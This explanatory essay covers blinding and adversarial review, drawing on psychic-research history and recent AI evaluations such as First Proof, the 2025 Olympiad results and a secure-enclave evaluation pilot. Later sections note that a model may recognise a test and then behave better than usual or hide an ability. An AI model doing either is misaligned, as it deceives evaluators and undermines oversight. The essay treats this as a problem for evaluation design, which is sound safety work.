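The Transparent Psi Project, which Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues reported in 2023, repeated a 2011 experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem. Bem had asked 100 students to guess which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after the guess. For erotic pictures, the students were right 53.1% of the time instead of the expected 50%, and Bem took this as evidence that they could sense the future.

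Kekecs and colleagues designed the new study with a panel that included both believers and sceptics. The software sent each response straight to a public archive, so nobody could quietly remove a bad session. Outside auditors monitored the work, and the plan fixed when the team could analyse the data and stop. The team stopped at the first of these points, after 2,115 people in several laboratories had made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures. They were right 49.89% of the time. With that many guesses, luck would typically shift the result by about a quarter of a percentage point, and Bem's figure was about twelve times that far away. Because the panel had approved the design before seeing any data, believers could not easily blame the design for the failure, and sceptics would have found it hard to reject a success.

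### First Proof's three rounds

AI evaluators have started to use similar agreements. First Proof, the test of AI on unpublished research mathematics, tightened its terms during 2026:

| Round | Who ran the systems | Terms fixed beforehand | Problems solved, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | The participants | Questions, encrypted answers and their release date | Google up to 6, OpenAI about 5, public efforts 3 |
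| June | The organisers | One run, public models only, grading by experts, publication of everything | Best system 6 or 7 |
| October | The organisers | Similar terms, plus negative marks for wrong answers | Best system 9 |

In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted *First Proof*, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less. They uploaded the proofs in encrypted form and promised to release them on 13 February. Nobody could copy the proofs before then, and the organisers could not change them after seeing the AI's attempts.

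The terms for human help were much looser. The paper invited people to experiment and asked them, "ideally", to share a complete transcript. But according to Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, First Proof's rules prohibited human mathematical input. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* therefore accuses OpenAI of breaking the rules when its staff suggested strategies for the model to retry. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules about how people should work on the problems. OpenAI had disclosed its help, but without a signed agreement, the two sides had no agreed definition of working alone.

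OpenAI was also still training its model that week. The model solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued, so the five successes did not all come from the same version of the model. The company initially believed a sixth proof was right but later withdrew it.

Google's team said that its system, Aletheia, had received no human help. Experts disagreed about one of its six proofs. In the organisers' tests, the best public models had solved only two problems, and outsiders who built scaffolds around such models added one more. The companies might have had better models, better scaffolds or undisclosed help from mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, but nobody outside the companies could tell which.

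For the June round, participants had to submit working code and agree to let First Proof publish it, along with all outputs and logs, on 10 June. Mathematicians who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies until the end of September. First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic but could not use them to pay its editors and directors.

The organisers also defined a pass more precisely. A proof with a gap could pass with "minor revisions" only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair. A correct proof could not fail for poor writing or missing citations.

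Contributors wrote down beforehand how hard and original they thought their problems were. Richard Schwartz had adapted his from a theorem about paper Möbius bands that took him about four years, on and off, to prove. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Because he had written this prediction down, nobody could later claim that the systems had matched his four years of work, or dismiss an original solution as routine if a system had found one.

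The conditions for entry that Abouzaid and colleagues list for the June test do not cover who gets a second run after a technical fault. ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, produced nothing on the sixth problem because of such a fault, while ChatGPT's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry. A rule on second runs is easier to agree on before the test, when nobody knows whose score it would raise.

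In October, submissions were scored from −1 to 1 and needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. A blank answer scored zero, so a system with low confidence in its proof did better to submit nothing. Participants need to know such a rule beforehand because it affects when a system should give up. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, cost $1,888 to run, while GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven problems, cost $36. Running costs are also a test condition, and the two sides can agree to cap them.

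OpenAI had no such public agreement when it released results on 372 open problems that same month. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate about 9%. OpenAI classed only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Both rates are remarkable for open problems, but comparing them with a later model's requires knowing which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose and what it counted as a solution. The company published its prompts for only ten of the results.

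### Two gold medals in 2025

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. AI has since solved much harder problems, but the announcements are a useful example of competitors choosing their own test conditions.

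*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Olympiad coordinators graded Google's answers by the same criteria as the students' and gave them 35 of 42 points. OpenAI did not take part in the official arrangement for AI companies. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists graded its answers. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) argues that even "officially graded" is misleading if it means consulting a few individual coordinators. However, the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google's score.

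The grading covered only the finished proofs. Dolinar said that the Olympiad could not validate how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google's announcement includes a similar warning. It also discloses that the model's instructions contained general hints for Olympiad problems and that it had access to a collection of good solutions to other problems. How much such hints help depends on their wording. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* asks whether the companies had published their exact prompts, and says that including the number 6 anywhere in the prompt for the fourth problem would basically be cheating.

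Tao wrote at the time that the capability of AI tools varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance they get and on how people report the results. In a post quoted by The Sizzle, he warned against simple comparisons between models, or between models and students, without a controlled method "that was not self-selected by the competing teams". A model scored on the best of several attempts, for example, is like a group of students who hand in only their best answer. The companies and the Olympiad could have agreed on the prompt, the computing budget and the number of attempts before the contest. The companies' two scores would then have been comparable with each other, though still not with the students'.

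### Fixing a file without showing it

Some terms, such as the questions or someone's prediction of the result, have to stay secret until the test is over. A *cryptographic commitment* fixes a file without revealing it. It uses a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a string that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives 185f8db3. Anyone can quickly calculate a file's hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

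A laboratory that wants to test Tern, the invented coding agent, on a secret set of bugs could proceed like this:

1. It puts the bugs, the correct repairs and the scoring rules in a file.
2. It adds a long random string to the file. Without this, someone could guess the contents of a very simple file. If it said only "yes" or "no", a reader could hash both words and see which one matched.
3. It calculates the hash and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date that it cannot later alter.
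4. After the test, it releases the whole file, including the random string.
5. Anyone can hash the released file. If the result matches the published hash, the file has not changed.

First Proof's encrypted answers served the same purpose. If OpenAI had published a hash of its list of 4,000 problems before starting, readers could have checked that the company had not removed any failures from the list.

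Commitments also help when each side suspects the other. In 1998 the Dutch researcher Dick Bierman discussed an online precognition experiment with Randi. Participants would respond first, and then a computer controlled by a sceptic would choose the target. This stopped Bierman from cheating, but the sceptic could still deliberately choose a target that did not match the response. With a commitment, Bierman would publish only a hash of each response before the sceptic chose the target, then reveal the response afterwards, so neither could adjust their choice to the other's. They would also have to agree that a response Bierman failed to reveal counted as a miss.

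A matching hash proves only that the file is the same one. The file may contain wrong answers, someone may have leaked it, or someone may have faked a log of an AI's work before hashing it. A matching hash also doesn't prove that there was only one file. Someone could appear to predict ten coin tosses by publishing a hash for each of the 1,024 possible sequences under different names and later revealing only the correct one. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing where the commitments will appear and how many there will be. They should also give an outsider a sealed copy, because publishing a hash doesn't force anyone to release a file that turns out to be embarrassing.

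## Who should be kept blind, and to what?

A cryptographic commitment stops people from changing a secret file, but the two sides still have to decide who may read it and when. Keeping the questions secret is only part of blinding, because each participant can bias a test in a different way:

| Participant | Should not know | Error this prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task writer | Which systems will take the test, and how they do on draft questions | Questions that suit one system or trip up another |
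| Developer | The questions and answers, until the system is frozen | Training or tuning the system on the test |
| Operator | The answers and, where possible, which system is running | Hints, or more patience with a favourite |
| Model | The answers, and that this is a test | Copying, or behaving differently from usual |
| Grader | Who or what produced each answer | Leniency towards a favourite, or harshness towards machines |
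| Analyst | Which results belong to which system, until the analysis is finished | Choosing the calculation that gives the preferred winner |

Nobody can be blind to everything. A grader often needs the correct answer, and an operator who installs a system will know which one it is. Somebody also has to keep the list of which label belongs to which system, preferably a person who never talks to the graders.

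### The blindfolded patients of 1784

The physician Anton Mesmer claimed that an invisible fluid, which he called animal magnetism, ran through all living things, and that he could cure illness by directing it. In 1784 a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier investigated. Mesmer refused to let anyone test whether the fluid existed, so the commissioners worked with Deslon, a doctor and former associate of his. Deslon's patients often had a "crisis", in which they fainted or went into convulsions. The commissioners accepted that the crises happened and wanted to know whether the fluid or the patients' expectations caused them.

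In Franklin's garden, Deslon magnetised an apricot tree. He had chosen the subject, a boy of about twelve whom he considered sensitive. The commissioners blindfolded the boy and led him to four other trees. Some of the commissioners stood between the boy and Deslon to block any signals. At the fourth tree, about 24 feet from the magnetised one, the boy fainted. Deslon's explanation was that all trees contain some magnetism. The commissioners replied that a sensitive person could not then walk through a garden without risking convulsions.

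Their best evidence came from a seamstress, Mademoiselle B., because they varied what she believed separately from what they did to her:

| What she believed | What was happening | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deslon was magnetising her from behind a door | Nothing | A crisis in the third minute |
| A lady wanted to discuss some sewing | A commissioner was magnetising her through a paper screen | Half an hour of cheerful conversation |
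| The same commissioner was magnetising her | He was | Symptoms within three minutes, then a full crisis |

The third trial followed immediately after the second, so nobody could argue that she was less sensitive than usual that day.

The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical trials, describes the commission's experiments as the first known blind comparisons of two treatments. Lavoisier's written plan assigned one commissioner to question the patient, another to write everything down and a third to imitate Deslon. Everyone else, including Deslon, had to keep silent, even if the patient seemed unconscious.

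Only the patients were blind, however. Under the plan, the questioner was to slant his questions so that patients would believe they were being treated. The commissioners who recorded the results knew whether they really were, and already suspected imagination. Leading questions were acceptable in a test of suggestion, but they would ruin an ordinary comparison of treated and untreated patients. The recorder's knowledge probably mattered little when a crisis was loud enough to hear through a closed door, but it could have mattered more for a mild symptom, such as a feeling of warmth.

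### How judges matched transcripts without psychic powers

Experimenters can believe that a judge is blind when he is not. In the 1970s Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, the physicists who had tested Uri Geller, studied what they called *remote viewing*. A team drove to a randomly chosen place nearby, such as a church or a railway bridge, while a subject stayed in the laboratory and described whatever came to mind. After a series of sessions, a judge visited each place and ranked the transcripts by how well they fitted it. According to the National Academies' review *Paranormal Phenomena*, the judge ranked the right transcript first at seven of the nine places for the first subject, Pat Price, when chance would give about one.

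Marks and Kammann (1978), in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, reported repeating the experiments without success. Marks also borrowed Price's transcripts from the judge, Arthur Hastings, and found many clues in them to the order of the sessions, as he recounts in *Remote Viewing Revisited* (1982). In one transcript, Targ remarked, "Nothing like having 3 successes behind you", so that session had to be the fourth. The laboratory had also given Hastings the list of places in the order in which the team visited them. Puthoff denied this in a 1978 letter but conceded two years later that it had happened by mistake.

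To test how well judges could match transcripts to places using only the clues, Marks gave the clues to judges in New Zealand without the descriptions. These judges had the list of places but could not visit them, and they matched Price's transcripts as accurately as Hastings had. Marks then repeated the test with six transcripts from a second subject, Hella Hammid, and included a map that Hastings had received. Ranking the right transcript first at all six places gives a total of 6, and random ranking averages 21. Three judges in New Zealand scored 10, 8 and 8. Hastings, who had read the descriptions and seen the places, scored 9.

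One of the three explained that he had grouped the transcripts into pairs by date. Two came from the same morning, and the map showed the pumpkin patch and the railway bridge were very close together. A later transcript mentioned the pumpkin field as somewhere the subject had already been, so he assigned the morning pair to those two places. He got four of the six right but swapped the other two because Targ had joked "I'll see you in church" before leaving for a merry-go-round.

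The experimenters replied in *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments* that this explanation was post hoc. The National Academies' review notes that they accepted that Price's transcripts contained clues but argued that these were not enough to account for the results. Marks proved that someone could get equally good scores from the clues alone, though not that Hastings had used them. That is enough to undermine the experiment, because the judging was supposed to exclude ordinary sources of information.

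Removing the dates would have left another fault, which the National Academies consider more serious and which Ray Hyman and a researcher named Kennedy each pointed out in 1979. After each session, the experimenters took the subject to see the place she had tried to describe. A subject who has just visited a tower is unlikely to describe a tower next time, so her second transcript will probably fit the second place better than it fits the first, even if she is guessing. The remedy is to make a separate set of possible places for each session and compare each transcript only with its own set.

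A helper who seems unimportant can also spoil the blinding. In a later experiment, a subject in Detroit described places in Rome, and one of the experimenters translated her descriptions into Italian for the judges. He had been to those places, so he could have unintentionally chosen words that fitted the right one.

### Private questions and new questions

A common failure in AI testing is that the model has already seen the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions for about half of the 31 models it examined. The paper also cites evidence that leaked questions raise scores more in larger models.

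Evaluators can keep their questions off the internet, but to test a commercial model they normally have to send the questions to its developer's computers in readable form. The developer may promise not to store them, but the evaluators cannot easily check this. Even an honest company might accidentally include the questions in later training data.

Questions written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data, but later models may have trained on them. The protection is incomplete even for the original model, because an agent with web access can look up an answer, and a question that seems new may be an old one reworded.

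A recently trained model can also have an advantage without knowing any answers. FutureSearch, a company that has models forecast events as if from an earlier date, checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's web searches for terms that only became relevant later, and found none. But it could not rule out that Opus 5 searched more effectively because its training data included more of the recent news. The models FutureSearch compared had finished training at different times between June 2025 and May 2026.

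### Forecasts whose answers nobody knows

Questions about future events have no answers to leak. Metaculus, a forecasting website, relies on this in its programme *FutureEval* (2026), which gives AI models a fixed prompt on open questions and scores them as the answers become known. Developers can also enter their own forecasting bots in tournaments. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament with 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions for comparison.

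Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals for each season. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
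| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result had a *p*-value of 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. That does not prove they were equal. The *p*-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could really have been about six points better. The bots' improvement since 2025 is much too large for luck to explain.

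The result applies to a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Organisers need to pick the ten best bots using different questions from those in the comparison. Otherwise luck will inflate the team's score, just as it inflates the score of the best of many model versions.

Forecasting tests can also leak information when an event is practically settled before the question closes, or when a forecaster sees somebody else's estimate. ForecastBench, another forecasting test, gave its forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of them had done worse than that price by 11 August. None had clearly beaten it, once he allowed for the number of forecasters tested. A program that copied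 the price would therefore have ranked near the top. Organisers can hide the price, or report how much each forecaster improves on it.

Forecasting tests also take time, and they cannot replace tests of most other abilities. For example, waiting three months won't show whether a program has a security flaw.

### Can graders and models be blind?

First Proof again hid the systems' names from its referees in October. The referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). This helps with blinding, because a referee who dislikes a system's prose can mark down the exposition without calling the proof wrong.

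The referees knew, however, that they were grading AI. To find out whether they were harsher on machines, the organisers would have had to mix in some human proofs, formatted and labelled the same way. Style could still reveal which proofs came from machines, since systems have favourite phrases and ways of laying out an argument. An editor could rewrite every proof in one house style, but might repair a gap or introduce an error. The editor should therefore not know who wrote each proof, and referees should be able to check a doubtful step against the original.

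Blinding is easier when every answer has a fixed form, such as a crystal structure, because there is no prose style for a rater to recognise. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a program that proposes crystal structures, one of them guided by experts' preferences. A rater who did not know which version had made which structure preferred the guided version's in 65% of comparisons, excluding ties, although a single rater is limited evidence.

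Keeping the model blind is harder, because it may infer that it is being tested from unusually tidy instructions, an invented company name or a temptation that seems too convenient. It might then behave better than usual or hide an ability. Evaluators can make detection less likely by building tasks from real requests, with the users' permission, and by removing signs that they are tests. They cannot remove every sign, particularly in tests of dangerous behaviour, where a fully realistic task could do real harm.

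How much it matters whether a model can detect that it is being tested depends on the claim. A model that proves a hard theorem has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the test. If it fails, it may not have used its full ability. If it behaves well, the evaluators need to know whether it would do the same when it detected no monitoring.

### A secret model and secret questions

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which outsiders tested one of its models without showing it their questions and without seeing the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. The paper by Trask and colleagues followed in November. It relies on a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The full procedure works like this:

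1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code.
2. One side starts an enclave on a cloud computer. The only special power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides ask for *attestation*, which is proof of what software the enclave is running. The chip hashes the software and signs the result with a key based on a secret that the manufacturer built into it. Each side checks that the hashes match the software it expects, and sends nothing until they do.
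4. Each side uploads its private files through an encrypted connection, along with its code. It may black out trade secrets in the code, but a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing without both approvals.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

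The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model well behind Google's best. AVERI, a non-profit institute that studies AI auditing, tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the organisation MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff assessed the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content in a local context, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. (OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the test.)

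The paper reports no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure can be carried out, but not that it changes the results. The pilot was still a considerable advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data. Trask and colleagues write that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, not the extra computing.

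In the pilot, "double-blind" meant that neither organisation could see the other's files. In medicine, it usually means that neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received the treatment. AVERI's staff, however, knew whose answers they were assessing, and nothing stopped Gemini from recognising a safety test.

The pilot also required more trust than the full procedure should. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude against them. But Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code was too difficult to convert to approved functions in time, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that the hashes matched. Trask and colleagues disclose all this, and AVERI knew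 when it accepted the arrangement that some code would stay hidden.

Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and all 30 come from organisations that took part. These ties are no reason to think the account is false, but a security team with no stake in the project should try to extract the questions from such an enclave before evaluators rely on it.

Evaluators also cannot tell from attestation whether the model in the enclave is the one customers use, because they cannot see the weights. They could send some less sensitive questions to both the enclave model and the customer model and compare the answers.

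### What secrecy costs

People can find errors in public questions, as reviewers did in SWE-bench Verified and several physics benchmarks. If those questions had been secret, outsiders would have had to accept the scores.

Blinding can also become an excuse for withholding evidence. When Marks asked for the remote-viewing transcripts in 1979, Puthoff answered that "premature disclosure would prevent further blind analysis work". The concern was reasonable, but Puthoff did not commit to a release date, and Marks was still waiting three years later.

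A release date fixed in advance prevents this. First Proof announced that it would publish the October problems, the human solutions and the referees' reports on 14 October, the day grading was due to end. But publishing the problems means the organisers need ten new ones for the next round.

Evaluators who want to reuse most of their questions can release a random sample. Suppose a laboratory has 500 questions and an outsider picks 50 at random for publication. If a tenth of the questions are faulty, the chance that all 50 are sound is less than 1%. If experts check the 50 and find no faults, the share of faulty questions in the whole set is probably below 6%. The laboratory should not choose the sample, since it would be tempted to publish its best questions. It should also retire the questions that are published.

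Outside auditors can read all the questions under a confidentiality agreement. They should answer some before seeing the official solutions, because people who have read a solution often overlook its mistakes. They can also investigate specific complaints, such as a developer's suspicion that the grader rejected correct answers. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, so the laboratory should record who opened which files.

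### Did the blinding hold?

Participants' assurances are weak evidence that blinding held. Puthoff wrongly assured Marks that the judge had not known the order of the places. Marks got better evidence by removing the information the judges were supposed to use and testing whether they could still succeed with what was left. AI evaluators can do the same by deleting the essential facts from a question and checking whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, it has probably seen the question before, or something in the wording gives the answer away.

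Evaluators can test the blinding by asking graders to guess which system wrote each answer before the names are revealed. If thirty referees each guessed at random which of five systems wrote a proof, about six would be right on average, and twelve or more would be right only about 1% of the time. A higher score than chance predicts may mean that a name leaked, or that referees attributed the best proofs to the system with the best reputation. Asking referees for their reasons and comparing their guesses on proofs of similar quality would help to distinguish the two explanations.

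To check for leaked questions, evaluators can compare a model's scores on private questions they have used before and on newly written ones. Suppose a model gets 70% of 200 old questions right and 58% of 200 new ones. Luck would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, but the new questions might be harder. To test this, the evaluators can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before they first used the old questions. If that model does equally well on both sets, a leak is the most likely explanation for the newer model's gap.

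They can also plant a distinctive wrong answer in the private answer file and leave that question unscored. A model that later gives the same wrong answer has probably learned from the file. If no model does, the file may still have leaked, since models don't retain everything in their training data.

To check whether a model can tell when it is being tested, evaluators can mix unlabelled records of tests and ordinary use and ask the model to sort them. If it does much better than chance, they cannot assume that it was unaware of being tested. They would still need to find out whether awareness changed its behaviour, for example by making the same tasks look more or less like a test and comparing the results.

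## What should an adversarial reviewer do?

Somebody has to plant the false answers, check the sealed files and ask how a test could have gone wrong. An *adversarial reviewer* is a person whose task is to find how a claimed success could be false, and who has the access to do it. The work splits into four roles:

| Role | Task | Access | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainer | Lists counter-explanations before the test | The exact claim, the draft protocol and any earlier demonstrations | A dated list, with the control that deals with each explanation or a note that none does |
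| Imitator | Tries to get the same result without the claimed ability | A copy of the test and its scoring code, with unlimited attempts | A working imitation, or a record of the methods that failed |
| Observer | Checks that the run follows the protocol | The room or the live logs, and the power to pause and inspect | A timed record of every departure from the protocol |
| Grading critic | Looks for wrong verdicts | The answers, official solutions and grading rules, without the systems' names | Disputed verdicts with specific evidence, for someone else to decide |

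In a small test one person can fill several of these roles, but nobody should rule on her own objections.

### Explaining and imitating a success

*Money for old rope?* (Wiseman, 1998) describes how Wiseman's research unit, a team of psychologists and magicians, listed the ordinary explanations for a psychic claim and then designed a test to exclude them. A television producer asked him to test three psychics who regularly sent the press predictions about crimes. The psychics might have been making many predictions and publicising only the hits, or making vague predictions and later remembering them as accurate.

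The police supplied three objects from crimes they had already solved, and the psychics handled them and described what had happened. Three students who claimed no powers did the same. Someone who knew the facts scored every suggestion from one to seven. The psychics averaged about four, which might have looked respectable without the students' average of about five. Three people on each side are too few to show that students guess better than psychics, but people clearly didn't need special powers to score as well as the psychics did.

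The students were acting as imitators. An imitator can also show that an explanation experts have dismissed is possible. Uri Geller's supporters said he had altered the "memory" of nitinol, an alloy that springs back to a shape set by intense heat. They argued that this required a heat source of about 500°C, which he didn't have. Diaconis reports that Martin Gardner easily altered it with pliers, and even with his teeth.

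Breaking a control is another way to test it. Diaconis and other magicians went to Denver to watch Ted Serios, who claimed to project mental pictures onto Polaroid film. Several news teams had brought their own film, and Diaconis secretly swapped about 20 boxes of it for marked film to check whether anyone had exposed it beforehand. Nobody had, but the ease of the swap showed that the investigators had no real control over their most important material. The magicians later duplicated Serios's pictures in several ways. Swapping materials can spoil a test, so a reviewer who copies Diaconis should do it in a rehearsal or tell whoever is in charge.

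An imitator of Tern, the invented coding agent, might submit the broken programs unchanged or write a script that undoes the latest edit to each one. If the script passes the hidden tests for 20 of the 200 bugs, passing those 20 is poor evidence of repair skill, though Tern may still have repaired them properly. The laboratory can report Tern's score on the other 180 separately.

### What the observer needs

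Serios held a small paper tube against his forehead and occasionally in front of the lens. On one trial Diaconis thought he saw Serios slip something into the tube, and asked to look. Several of the scientists jumped up and shouted that he couldn't do that. Serios put the tube in his pocket, and nobody searched him.

If an observer cannot stop a trial, nobody can check her suspicions. The same would be true in an AI test if the developer refused to let an observer examine an unexplained network connection she had noticed. The signed protocol should specify what the observer may inspect, and that a trial doesn't count if the claimant refuses an inspection.

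Observers can see faults that a published report omits. In 1979 the parapsychologist Susan Blackmore visited Carl Sargent's laboratory in Cambridge to learn why his results differed from those at Surrey, where she worked. In eight days she saw several errors in how the staff followed the protocol and randomised the trials, but she writes that the source of the errors was unknown (Blackmore, 1987).

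Blackmore's report led to a long dispute over possible malpractice. Psi Encyclopedia's *Blackmore-Sargent Controversy* quotes David Marks, who in 2020 still set aside evidence from ganzfeld experiments partly because it included Sargent's contested studies. An observer can make such disputes easier to settle by recording each departure from the protocol when it happens and keeping guesses about motive out of the log. The laboratory should be able to respond in the same document.

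Gardner wanted hidden cameras in psychic research. In Storm and Phillips, Peter Phillips objects that filming people without their knowledge would have got him into trouble with his university's committee on human subjects. Observers can avoid this problem by telling everyone that cameras will be running, without revealing what each one can see.

### *Nature*'s visit to Jacques Benveniste

In the summer of 1988, *Nature* sent three reviewers to a laboratory near Paris whose work it had just published. Jacques Benveniste, a French government scientist, had reported that an antibody still affected human white blood cells after extreme dilution, as if the water remembered it. The result seemed to support homeopathy. *Criticism Builds Over Nature Investigation* (Dixon, 1988) reports that *Nature* had asked for independent replications before publishing and had called the findings "unbelievable"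 in an editorial. The reviewers, none of them an immunologist, were John Maddox, a physicist and the journal's editor; Walter Stewart, a fraud investigator; and James Randi.

The investigators videotaped the researchers, photographed the notebooks and put secret codes on the tubes so that nobody reading the results would know which tubes held the diluted antibody. According to Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory*, the codes were wrapped in tinfoil, sealed in an envelope and stuck to the ceiling. People also watched Randi because of his "reputation for sleight of hand".

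The codes mattered because reading the results required judgement, and the reader had previously known which tube was which. The Skeptic's *Is there antibody there?* reports that the tests were adequately blinded three times and were negative each time. The team concluded that the researchers had found what they wanted to find. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nature of Science* reports that the team accused them of self-delusion, not fraud.

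Benveniste compared the visit to the "Salem witch hunts". He accepted that he and his colleagues might be "wrong in good faith", but said this was ordinary science, not a crime. Shneour (1989), in *The Benveniste Case*, complained that people had answered the question of fraud too glibly. The team's report had carefully avoided alleging fraud.

The coded tubes were a good control. An unpleasant atmosphere would not explain why the effect appeared when the reader knew the codes and vanished when she didn't. How much three failures prove depends on how often the experiment normally worked. Three failures in a row would happen by chance one time in a thousand if it usually succeeded nine times in ten, but one time in eight if it succeeded only half the time. Benveniste and the visitors could have agreed on the usual success rate beforehand.

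The conduct of the visit is harder to defend. During one crucial test, Randi had the laboratory laughing at his magic tricks while people were trying to concentrate. *Nature* had also published the paper, chosen the investigators, included its own editor among them and then published their verdict. An immunologist chosen by both sides would have made the team more competent and its report harder to dismiss.

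### Collins and Gardner on magicians in the laboratory

Researchers can ask a magician for help before or during an experiment. In 1983 the sociologist Harry Collins argued in *New Scientist* that magicians need not be present, because requiring them would hinder research too much. According to Storm and Phillips's summary, he proposed that experimenters publish a strict protocol and challenge magicians to produce an apparently paranormal effect under it.

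Gardner wanted magicians to be much more involved in the testing. He had written in 1980 that when a former magician claims psychic powers, a well-informed magician should design the tests and attend them. He was answering a letter from Charles Crussard and J. Bouvaist, two French researchers who believed that Jean-Pierre Girard could bend metal bars with his mind. Both the letter and the reply appeared in The New York Review of Books.

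Crussard and Bouvaist had taken real precautions, marking the bars, driving them to the test in a different car from Girard's and checking the marks afterwards. They also said that seven well-known illusionists had seen the metal deform and found no sign of faking. Gardner replied that readers didn't know who these illusionists were, whether they had helped to design the tests, or whether they had been in the room. He didn't think watching a videotape could substitute for being there. The published report was also selective, describing only eight of about 150 experiments.

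Collins's challenge tests the protocol, while Gardner's observer can also notice when people fail to follow it. A protocol that no magician can beat gives no protection if the experimenter leaves the box unlocked. But a single magician in the room may miss a method that one of fifty challengers would have found.

A protocol may have a weakness even if nobody finds it during a challenge. If each magician has a 30% chance of finding it, five working independently will all miss it about 17% of the time. The experimenters should therefore report how many people tried, how long they spent and what they stood to win.

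Collins's proposal suits AI particularly well. An evaluator can give outsiders a copy of a software test and pay anyone who gets a passing score from a program that lacks the ability. The outsiders can make thousands of attempts without delaying the research. Gardner's observer is still necessary on the day of the test, but she mostly needs to know the protocol and read the logs, so she doesn't have to be the best at breaking tests.

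### Does a conjuror's skill transfer?

Some psychologists have suggested that magicians understand the human mind better than scientists do, because every performance is a small experiment. In *Expertise in magicians*, Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole (2025) tested this idea with 197 magicians who had performed for an average of 26.5 years. The magicians imagined a trick in which the performer names a number that a spectator is thinking of, and predicted how impressed spectators would be if the number came from 1 to 4, from 1 to 10, and so on up to any number at all.

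The magicians expected much stronger reactions as a lucky guess became less likely. In an earlier experiment, these odds had hardly affected real viewers' reactions. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that viewers never thought the performer was guessing, so the odds didn't interest them. The magicians may also have exaggerated the differences because they rated all six versions side by side.

Wincza and Kuhn (2025), in *Challenging Magicians' Intuitive Insights*, asked 201 magicians about other common beliefs and then tested them on audiences. Magicians thought that naming a card aloud feels like a freer choice than picking one from the pack, but participants felt the opposite. Participants were also no more impressed by a trick that happened in the spectator's own hand than by one elsewhere.

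Magicians do better on some questions. In earlier research, they predicted very accurately how often people would take a card that the performer had placed in a favourable position. They also judged fairly well which secret methods the public knows about, though they underestimated how many people have heard of invisible thread. Most of them learn by watching audiences and seldom use questionnaires, so they find out whether a trick works but not always why.

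A reviewer may only need to know which tricks work, without knowing why they work. Skeptical Inquirer (1987) describes a card trick called "Out of This World", which ends with every card's colour correctly guessed, although neither the spectator nor the magician has seen any of the colours during the dealing. It looks double-blind and needs no sleight of hand. A magician who knows the trick can warn an experimenter about the procedure without having any theory of attention.

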